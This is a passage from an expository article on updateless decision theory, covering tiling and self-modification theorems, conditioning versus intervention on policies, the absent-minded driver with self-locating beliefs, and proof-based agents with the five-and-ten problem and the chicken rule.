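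He also wants problems to be *calibrated*, meaning roughly that the beliefs given to the agent match what happens when it faces the problem. The Smoking Lesion problem can fail this test. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. But causal agents all smoke, with or without the lesion, so these statistics can't be true of them.

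If the relevant beliefs are calibrated, UDT gives an optimal procedure for each problem, but no single UDT procedure is optimal for all problems. Someone also has to supply the prior, whereas causal and evidential agents need only the beliefs they have when they choose. Demski considers the need for a prior a real disadvantage of UDT.

### Trusting a later self

Demski and colleagues find their theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying even where fairness holds. One computation chooses everything, so the agent has no separate later decision to trust. If the agent runs the computation again at each step, it still does no significant reasoning about its later self.

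They want tiling results that satisfy the *Vingean principle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out in 2013. Such a result should allow for the possibility that the trusting agent can't predict what the trusted agent will do. The trusting agent then has to base its trust on more abstract facts, much as someone can hand a chess game to a stronger player without knowing which moves the player will make. Demski therefore isn't satisfied with results about imagined machines that can foresee the output of any computation, including their own, because it is easy to trust an agent when you know everything it will do.

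A UDT 1.0 agent has a later self to trust, since it chooses one action while uncertain about the others, but it can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In the button game, it presses red if it strongly expects to press red on its other turn. If it can also press green now and rewire itself to press green next time, it does so because that is worth $10. It then acts as UDT 1.1 would have.

The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *policy coordination*. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but green looks worse than red on each turn.

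Policy coordination and policy fairness together imply that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Suppose it did, after some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good overall as the policy that includes the rewrite. By coordination, the effective policy's action after that observation must then look at least as good as the rewrite. But that action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for the rewrite.

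The theorem depends almost entirely on policy coordination. The agent trusts its separate choices because the theorem assumes that they fit together well, which the paper calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

### The value of an unknown move

The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Its first assumption, *limited self-modification*, allows an edit to change only one reply, in a different situation, and doesn't let it force further edits. Four more assumptions show that such an edit isn't worth making:

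1. *Fine-grained fairness*: Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then giving the forced reply anyway. It is therefore worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a reply later.
2. *Faith in joint argmax*: Suppose the agent knows only that its later reply will be the one from the best pair, and not which reply that is. It must still expect to do at least as well as the best pair would.
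3. *Action coordination*: The agent is certain that the later reply in the best pair is also the one UDT 1.0 would choose by itself.
4. *Knowledge of decision procedure*: The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later. Supposing that it does so therefore adds no information, and it can drop the supposition.

The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much to the agent as rewiring itself. The agent concludes this from knowing its decision rule, without knowing which replies the rule will produce.

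Any of these assumptions can fail. The assumption of limited self-modification fails if the agent can replace its whole decision procedure at once, for example by swapping UDT 1.0 for UDT 1.1. The assumption is a serious restriction, because an agent that wants a different decision theory would probably want to make that kind of change. Demski and colleagues think they can relax it considerably, but they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

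Fine-grained fairness fails if rewiring takes time or materials that pretending to be rewired doesn't. Knowledge of decision procedure fails if the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its own program has a fault. Such an agent might sensibly hard-wire an important reply.

Action coordination fails in the button game, where the best pair is green and green but UDT 1.0 chooses red. It can also fail when one later action is better whatever the agent does first, as some payoffs in an unsigned, unreviewed follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, illustrate. Suppose an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then picks X or Y:

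| | Then X | Then Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.1 |

X is always better than Y by 0.1. But suppose the agent believes that it will pick Y if it goes left and X if it goes right. When it evaluates the second choice separately, it treats that choice as evidence about the first, so X looks worth 0.2 and Y looks worth 0.8, and it picks Y. Going left is then worth 0.8, but going left and rewiring itself to pick X is worth 0.9, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

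Faith in joint argmax is the assumption that worries the authors most. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. To see why the theorem needs it, imagine a chess program that can hard-wire its next move now or leave the choice until later. Its beliefs give move A an 80% chance of winning and move B a 40% chance. But the program hasn't yet worked out which move its later comparison will favour, and gives each a probability of one half. If this uncertainty tells it nothing else about the game, it values leaving the choice until later at

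0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

and hard-wiring A at 0.8. It therefore rewrites itself to play A, although it would have played A anyway.

With two moves, the program could easily compare them now. With millions of possible positions it can't, which is why it leaves the thinking to a later self. Under faith in joint argmax, the agent doesn't need to know the move, but it must value the unknown move at least as highly as if it had found the best one. The paper concedes that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

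The unsigned follow-up shows that if this assumption fails slightly, so that the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then rewriting itself can look better by at most ε. In the chess example, the undervaluation and the apparent gain from rewriting are both 0.2. The manuscript also claims that the error averages out to zero for an agent that learns, but the argument relies on the agent facing the same choices repeatedly, so it helps little with a rewrite the agent can make only once.

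The assumptions also involve expectations about the agent's own expectations. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way for probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues hope to get more realistic beliefs from a modified logical inductor, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem for that case.

### Self-endorsement in asymmetric games

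Other theories meant to make commitments unnecessary face a similar test. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed after TDT, an agent works out what would happen if its decision function returned each possible action. In June 2025, the LessWrong user jackmastermind argued in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* that an FDT agent would sometimes want to become a different kind of agent.

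The example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. One of them becomes the guard and the other the inmate, at random. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. The guard's payoffs are one point higher throughout:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

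When the FDT agent observes "I am the guard", it considers changes to its function's output for that observation. The output for "I am the inmate" is a separate node in its graph, and neither output depends on the other, since a function can return different actions for different roles. The guard therefore treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so they get 0 and −1 instead of 4 and 3. Adding a common cause of both outputs doesn't help, because intervening on an output cuts the arrows into it.

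A commenter, Menotim, replied that the FDT paper already gives the solution in a footnote. According to the footnote, a version of FDT that chooses whole policies is preferable, but the paper uses a simpler version because the difference doesn't matter for the problems it discusses. jackmastermind accepted the correction and limited the criticism to the version the paper writes out in full.

But choosing a whole policy isn't enough if the agent has already updated on its role. A guard that counts only the guard's payoff would choose "guards defect, inmates cooperate", which gives it 6. An inmate that counts only the inmate's payoff would choose "inmates defect, guards cooperate", which gives it 5. Each then follows the part of its chosen policy that applies to its own role, so both defect.

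They cooperate if they judge by the prior, under which each is equally likely to have either role. The average payoff is then 3.5 if the agents in both roles cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and −0.5 if neither does. Cooperating raises the average whatever the other agent does, so even an agent that picks one action at a time cooperates.

jackmastermind assumed that the FDT agent does judge outcomes by the prior, and concluded that it would still defect. This overlooks the fact that the output for "guard" also settles what the twin does when the twin is the guard. The example works only against an agent that has updated on its role. The button game catches an agent that doesn't update but still chooses its actions separately.

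## What counts as a consequence of a policy

Two updateless agents can share a prior and choose whole policies, and still act differently, because they disagree about what would happen if they followed a given policy. The formulas for UDT given so far use conditioning, which treats the policy as evidence. The "do" operator of causal decision theory fits into the same place. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin calls the two versions updateless evidential and updateless causal decision theory:

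Conditioning: π* = argmax_π E[u | π* = π]

Intervention: π* = argmax_π E[u | do(π* = π)]

### Conditioning and intervention

Suppose the world has a hidden state s that may affect both which policy the agent follows and how things turn out. The two expectations are then

E[u | π] = Σₛ P(s | π) · E[u | s, π]

E[u | do(π)] = Σₛ P(s) · E[u | s, π]

An agent that conditions on its policy revises its belief about s each time it imagines a different policy, while an agent that intervenes cuts the arrow from s to the policy and so keeps the same belief about s. Both agents count everything downstream of the policy as a consequence, so both pay in counterfactual mugging if the graph has an arrow from the policy to Omega's prediction.

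Functional decision theory evaluates choices by intervening on a graph. The graph contains a node for the output of the agent's decision function F, with arrows to everything that computes or predicts that output, such as the agent's own act, a twin's act and Omega's forecast. The agent evaluates an action with E[u | do(F(o) = a)], or a policy with E[u | do(F = π)]. According to LessWrong's wiki article on UDT, Soares says that Dai doesn't endorse this focus on graphs and wants an approach based on conditioning, using probabilities that represent uncertainty about logic. So UDT 1.1 as Dai prefers it differs from the main version of functional decision theory in that it chooses policies and conditions on them.

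The graph is hard to draw because there is no agreed rule for which mathematical facts are upstream of which others. *Operationalizing FDT* considers inferring the arrows from correlations in a limited reasoner's beliefs about logical facts. But a reasoner that already knows the facts gives each a probability of 0 or 1, so its beliefs about them have no correlations.

Some academic philosophers keep ordinary causation and apply it to policies. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends *policy-based causal decision theory*, arguing that causal decision theorists are right that causation is what matters but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations. The theory replaces the act in the usual causal formula with a policy. The policy has its own node in the causal graph and can influence both the prediction and the act. The agent also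 declines to condition on some of its observations.

Such a theory must specify what the policy node represents and when the policy comes into existence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. The agent's later commitments cannot cause that forecast, so a causal agent still takes both of Newcomb's boxes. A functional decision theorist can avoid the timing question, since a mathematical function has no date, but then needs the logical graph.

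### A hidden cause

Conditioning and intervention give different answers in the Smoking Lesion problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) replaces the lesion with a parasite and smoking with petting a kitten, because smoking is known to cause cancer.

Half of all agents have the parasite. It makes them ill, which lowers their utility by 10. It also makes them fond of cats, so 80% of them pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy agents. Petting the kitten is harmless and raises an agent's utility by 1. By Bayes' rule, an agent that pets the kitten has the parasite with probability 0.8, and an agent that doesn't pet it has the parasite with probability 0.2.

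With conditioning, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. With intervention, the probability of having the parasite stays at one half, so petting is worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and refraining is worth −5.

| Policy | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Leave it alone | −2 | −5 |

The agent observes nothing that could help it decide, so choosing by the prior makes no difference. The agent that conditions gives up a harmless pleasure because giving it up is evidence of good health.

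But an agent that knows its own algorithm might not see this correlation. Suppose the parasite influences the choice by producing an urge to pet the kitten, and the agent notices the urge. An updateless agent treats the urge as an observation, and its policy specifies what to do if the urge is present and what to do if it is absent. The parasite affects which part of the policy applies, but not which policy the agent has. The probability of having the parasite is therefore one half under every policy, so conditioning and intervention both give −4 for always petting and −5 for never petting.

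If the parasite rewrites the algorithm itself, an agent that reads its own code may learn something about its health from the code, but not from its choice. The code and the observation determine the output, so the output gives a perfect reasoner no further evidence.

A limited reasoner can know every line of its program without having worked out whether the program pets kittens. If it believes that the parasite tends to produce programs that do, then "my program pets the kitten" is still evidence of illness. To avoid that conclusion, it must also believe that the petting statistics don't apply to programs like its own. Demski's demand for calibrated beliefs would help, because figures collected from other people needn't hold for agents that all run one algorithm. So the kitten example isn't a decisive objection to conditioning, but it shows that anyone who prefers conditioning must explain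 where the agent's beliefs about its own program come from.

### Imperfect copies

Kollin's example favours conditioning. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and both try to follow the same ideal theory. Neither has the computing power to follow it exactly, so each uses its own approximation. The approximations are different functions, so they have separate nodes in the graph, and neither node is upstream of the other.

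For example, suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that intervenes holds fixed the probability q that the other cooperates. Its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so the agent defects whatever q is.

An agent that conditions on its own choice also treats that choice as evidence about the ideal theory. Suppose it initially thinks the ideal is equally likely to recommend either action, and that each approximation independently matches the ideal 90% of the time. The two agents then choose the same action with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 and defecting has one of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.72, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the approximations are accurate more than about 83% of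 the time.

One reply is that the two agents might be running the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to help, since there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents. Another reply is that the agent could intervene on the ideal theory, which both approximations depend on. Kollin finds this plausible on its face, but is unsure whether anyone can turn it into a principled method and whether an agent that reasons this way affects the other's choice. Without such a repair, intervention requires a similarity that real agents would rarely have. Conditioning also fails if the agents are bad enough at approximating.

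### Policies with probability zero

Conditioning has a more technical problem. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If the agent is certain that it will refuse Omega, the probability that it pays is zero. The expected utility of paying is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't compare paying with refusing. An agent that intervenes on its policy doesn't divide by the policy's probability. It needs only P(s) and E[u | s, π], but its model has to supply E[u | s, π] even for policies it will never follow.

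Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model to give every action some positive probability. They also assume that the agent's real policy is deterministic, and accept that the model therefore doesn't match reality. They consider only finite lifetimes, because a complete policy for an infinite lifetime typically has probability zero even when each of its actions is quite likely. If an agent gives each of its choices an independent probability of 0.9, a sequence of a hundred choices has a probability of about 0.00003, which approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

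A tiny positive probability makes the expression well defined, but using it can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent believes that it never pets kittens when healthy and does so one time in a million when it has the parasite. Conditional on petting, it is certain to have the parasite, so petting looks worth −9 and refraining about −5. The agent refrains, as it believed it almost always would, and so has little chance to find out that the belief is misleading. Defining consequences by formal proof and learning the values of untaken actions with a logical inductor both have related difficulties.

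### Evidence from the next action or the whole policy

Most decisions are part of a sequence. Everitt and colleagues found that evidential decision theory has two natural extensions to sequences, while causal decision theory has only one. The three theories differ in the probability they give to the agent's next observation, e, after a history h:

Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, later policy)

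Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence, and a policy-evidential agent also treats what it would do later as evidence. A causal agent could intervene on its whole later policy, but this wouldn't change the probability of the next observation, because later actions can't affect an earlier observation. The action and policy versions of causal decision theory are therefore the same.

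To show how the evidential theories differ, Everitt and colleagues add a doctor to the parasite problem. Seeing the doctor lowers the agent's utility by 4 and guarantees a cure. A healthy agent that stays at home will certainly meet a kitten, while an infected agent that stays at home will meet one with probability 0.2. As before, infected agents are more likely than healthy agents to pet a kitten they meet, so both kinds of evidential agent plan not to pet one.

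The action-evidential agent doesn't yet count that plan as evidence. It expects to be ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it does meet one and refrains, its probability of having the parasite falls to 1/21. Staying at home is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

which is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as a sign of health before it has met one. In the paper's calculation this raises the value of staying at home to about −3.5, so it doesn't see the doctor.

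That −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the paper's model, which gives the agent a second choice even when no kitten appears. This choice affects nothing, and the agent picks each option with probability one half. Since the policy specifies this choice too, conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the cases in which the agent has the parasite and meets no kitten. Without this choice, those cases would keep their full weight of 0.4. The other cases that fit the policy have weights of 0.02 (parasite, kitten left alone) and 0.4 (healthy, kitten left alone), so staying at home would be worth −10 × 0.42/0.82 ≈ −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor as well.

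The paper conditions on the agent's behaviour being consistent with a policy, but an agent that never meets a kitten is consistent with every policy about kittens. The intended contrast returns if what the agent *would* do with a kitten correlates with having the parasite. An agent that would refrain then has the parasite with probability 0.2, and staying at home is worth −2. Anyone who conditions on policies has to choose whether "my policy is π" means that the agent's actual behaviour is consistent with π or that the agent would follow π even in situations it never meets.

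Policy-evidential theory differs from UDT 1.1 because its agent still updates on its history. In another of the paper's examples, the agent may look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of looking and then taking only that box has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking only that box without looking. But once a policy-evidential agent has looked, it prefers to take both boxes, whatever it saw. It can't trust itself to look and then take only the opaque box, so it avoids looking. An updateless agent could look and still take only the opaque box.

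### The absent-minded driver

All the policies so far have been deterministic. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem in which a randomized policy does better than any deterministic one. A driver on the way home can leave the road at either of two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember having passed the first.

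The driver makes the same observation at both exits, so there are only two deterministic policies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver instead continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. The driver does better by tossing a suitable coin at each exit because the coin can lead to different actions at the two exits, which no deterministic policy allows.

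So UDT 1.1's recommendation depends on whether its list of policies includes random ones. The independence of the tosses also matters, because a driver who picked "always exit" or "always continue" at random before leaving would earn at most 1.

### When a causal agent can follow the best policy

A driver who reaches an exit doesn't know which one it is, so to reason causally there, they need a *self-locating belief*, a probability for being at each exit. Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows that under a particular rule for such beliefs, a causal agent can always endorse the policy UDT would choose.

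In a *memoryless Cartesian environment*, the agent moves through a series of states. In each state it sees an observation and chooses an action, possibly at random, based only on that observation. The environment then moves to a new state or ends with some payoff. For a policy π, let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff of taking action a in s and following π afterwards.

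The rule for beliefs is the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). When the agent sees an observation, it gives each state that produces that observation a probability proportional to N(s). *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls the rule "generalized thirding", after the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the person doesn't remember any earlier waking. A "thirder" who wakes gives heads a probability of one third.

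A causal agent that uses this rule can endorse π if every action that π sometimes takes after an observation maximises

Σₛ N(s) · Q(s, a)

over the states that produce the observation. Taylor proves that every policy with the highest prior expected payoff meets this condition. Suppose the agent shifts a small probability δ from action a to action b after some observation. It makes that change at every visit to the relevant states, so to a first approximation its prior expected payoff changes by

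δ · Σₛ N(s) · [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

If b looked better than an action a that the agent was using, this would be positive and the change would improve the policy, so the policy would not have been the best one.

For the driver with p = 2/3, the expected number of visits is 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second, so the probabilities of being at each are 3/5 and 2/5. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, where the same policy yields an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver is indifferent and has no reason to change the plan.

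The result depends on how the driver assigns probabilities to being at each exit. Suppose the driver instead gives each complete journey its ordinary probability and divides it equally among the exits reached on that journey. The driver is then at the first exit with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3. Exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so a causal driver abandons the best plan.

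Randomisation is also necessary. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, a causal driver who plans always to exit must be at the first exit, and would rather continue once and then exit at the second for a payoff of 4. One who plans always to continue is equally likely to be at either exit, and expects 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing. A causal driver would therefore reject both deterministic plans, but the same paper reports that such games always have a plan that a causal agent can endorse once random choices are allowed.

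Counterfactual mugging fits Taylor's framework if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. An agent that sees "heads" is then equally likely to be the real agent, who loses $10 by paying, or the copy, whose payment earns the real agent $100. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, the same as under the prior. A causal agent therefore pays if the copy cares about the real agent's money.

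The converse of the theorem fails because the condition only concerns small changes. Suppose the driver's payoffs were 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A driver who plans always to exit knows they are at the first exit, and compares 1 for exiting with 0 for continuing once and then exiting. The plan therefore meets the condition, although always continuing would earn 2. Pressing red twice in the button game meets it for the same reason. Taylor compares such policies to equilibria in which players who want the same thing are stuck with a bad outcome because no one can improve it alone. UDT 1.1 picks the best policy that meets the condition, while a causal agent with SIA may follow any policy that does.

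Evidential agents need a different rule for beliefs. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Vincent Conitzer, 2017) gives an example in which Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. At each waking she chooses Left, which pays 5 after heads, or Right, which pays 2 after tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.67, so she chooses Right. She counts the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once by treating her choice as settling both wakings. A comment under Taylor's post shows that an evidential agent can endorse the best policy if it instead divides the probability of each history among the wakings in that history. This is the rule that misled the causal driver.

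### Predictors that are not exact copies

Taylor's theorem requires any prediction to come from a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far causal reasoning with suitable self-locating beliefs can go without that requirement. For example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time behaves as if it tossed a coin, ran an exact copy of the agent on tails, and filled the opaque box at random on heads. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to being the copy. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the copy and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so she takes one box, for an expected gain of about $332,667.

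Imaginary copies can also reproduce some less simple relationships. If an agent cooperates with probability p, she may expect her twin to cooperate with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The twin then acts as if he ran three copies of her and followed the majority five times out of six. A fixed number of copies can produce only certain polynomials in p, but enough copies can approximate any continuous relationship as closely as desired. If the relationship is also differentiable, the agent can assign suitable beliefs without imagining copies. As in Taylor's proof, what matters is how a small change in her policy changes the other party's behaviour.

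The approach fails when behaviour changes discontinuously, as with a predictor that fills the box only if the agent's chance of taking one box reaches an exact threshold. Cooper and colleagues show that for some discontinuous problems, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always lets a causal agent follow the policy that is best according to the prior. Taylor leaves open a different case, in which the agent can simulate its predictor. The agent might then work out the prediction before it chooses, and an updateless agent would have to avoid updating on the result of its calculation.

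## Choosing by searching for proofs

In proof-based UDT, the agent has the source code of its world and of itself. It treats an outcome as the consequence of a policy if it can prove that the policy implies that outcome, rather than using conditional probabilities or a graph. *Ambient decision theory*, titled after another name for this approach, describes it as a variant of UDT that replaces Dai's "mathematical intuition" with first-order logic.

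### The algorithm

In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the world is a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent is a program A() that returns a policy. The agent has finite lists of policies and outcomes. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also be used to state and prove facts about programs.

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
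    for each policy π:
        if PA proves "A() = π implies E() = o":
            return π
return the first policy on the list
```

As usual in logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. A search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, so the algorithm needs a halting oracle to find out whether each proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the algorithm to define the best policy, not to be run.

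Newcomb's problem takes two lines of code:

```
opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = "one box", otherwise 0
return opaque if A() = "one box", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

The first line is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action. The agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the best conceivable outcome, $1,001,000, and finds none. It then looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,000,000. If A() returns "one box", both lines use that value and the program returns 1,000,000. This proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

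Soares and Fallenstein run the algorithm on a case of blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's original source code can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can lose nothing, $100 million or $150 million, and it considers losing nothing first. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, because the researcher would blackmail an agent that pays. It does find a proof that refusing leads to that outcome, so it refuses.

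As Dai noted, a predictor may use different code from the agent's that always gives the same answer. An agent that searches for proofs can discover this. Replacing each call to A() with a fixed answer and running the world program once for each action seems simpler, and it works if someone has marked all the calls. But an agent that substitutes answers only where it sees its own name will miss the predictor's equivalent code. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives this as the reason for studying the harder method of proof search.

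### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The world program U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. In *Embedded Agency*, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

"A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

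If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it seems bound to take the $10. This happens partly because a false statement implies anything. If the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false, so "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is true. So once the agent can prove that it doesn't take the $10, it can also prove that taking the $10 earns nothing.

This may look harmless, since the agent apparently needs some other reason to refuse the $10 before it can prove that it refuses. Löb's theorem shows that it doesn't. Suppose a system such as PA can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". According to the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "is provable":

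□(□P → P) → □P

PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the sentences P that it can prove anyway.

Now let P be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x is greater than y.
3. The agent therefore takes the $5.
4. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
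5. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. Hence, if P is provable, P is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the source code of A() and U(), so PA can prove the statement in step 6.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Each step is valid, and P is true. The agent's only mistake is to read "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" as a description of what it would get if it took the $10. Thinking longer won't correct this, because the agent makes P true by acting on it.

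Checking the agent's beliefs for accuracy wouldn't expose the mistake either. Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* introduced proof-searching agents of this kind, and a comment under it describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent's source of mathematical beliefs assigns 99% probability to both "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1.

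Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the trap when it reasons about itself, because it tries the best outcome first. If PA proved that the agent doesn't follow some policy, PA would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The agent would then follow it, unless it had already found another policy with the best outcome. Following it would make PA's proof wrong, so if PA proves only truths, misleading proofs never leave the agent with a worse outcome.

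The algorithm can still give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. PA proves that A() doesn't return Med, and therefore that if A() returns Med, it earns 3. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it outputs Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether that question makes sense for a rock with "Low" written on it.

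### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct repair, which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves the action would lead to.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

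People call the first step the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from U()'s code alone that taking the $10 implies a payoff of $10. Suppose it also proved that taking the $10 implies a payoff of $0. Together, the two theorems would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the system could prove this. By the first step, the agent would then take it, so the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, it can't prove the misleading theorem, and the agent takes the $10. By the same argument, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

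With a sound system, the agent never carries out the first step, but including it in the code is enough to keep the system from proving which action the agent will take. The rule would be dangerous if the system weren't sound, because an agent that used a faulty axiom to prove that it won't drive off a cliff would then drive off it.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own program, and that the rule is hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in Christiano and colleagues' system for self-referential probabilities, this may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal.

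*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before selecting it, and never at any other time. Anyone with a scan of its brain could use this to show that it is about to take the $5. If the agent learned this and applied the chicken rule, it would have to take the $10, which would not match the number it had pictured.

The second step can fail too, because in some worlds the system can't prove any particular utility for one of the actions. Slepnev's procedure has no fallback for this case.

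### Limits on proof length

An ordinary program has no oracle, so it has to stop searching at some point. Slepnev's 2010 agent collects every proof up to a fixed length and then takes the action with the highest proved utility. If its proofs are sound, it can't prove two different utilities for an action that it doesn't take. Otherwise, it could combine them to prove that it doesn't take the action, and from that prove that the action earns a billion dollars. It would then take the action, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't.

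This argument works only if the length limit leaves room for the combined proofs and the agent can find the proofs we intend it to use. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant" because one can't work it out from the world program alone. Simply removing the limit doesn't help, because an agent that stops once it has a proof for each action might stop at a misleading proof.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov 2012) adapts the chicken rule to limited proof searches. Suppose the intended proofs are at most L long. A misleading proof within the same limit would combine with an intended one to give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take some action. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that length and contradicts any prediction it finds about its action.

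The designer must know L in advance to use this method. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that L might depend on how far the agent checks, because that limit is part of the agent's code and could affect the length of proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this was possible and replied that the designer needs an L that remains an upper bound even when the agent checks further.

In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev has the agent set its own limit on proof length for the check. The agent searches until it has proved, for each action, what utility would follow from taking it. L is now the length of the longest of these proofs. The agent then searches for proofs shorter than 10ᴸ that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest utility according to the first proofs. Any proof about U() has to specify U(), so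 L is likely to be greater than the length of U()'s code. In simple problems, 10ᴸ is then more than enough to find the intended proofs as well.

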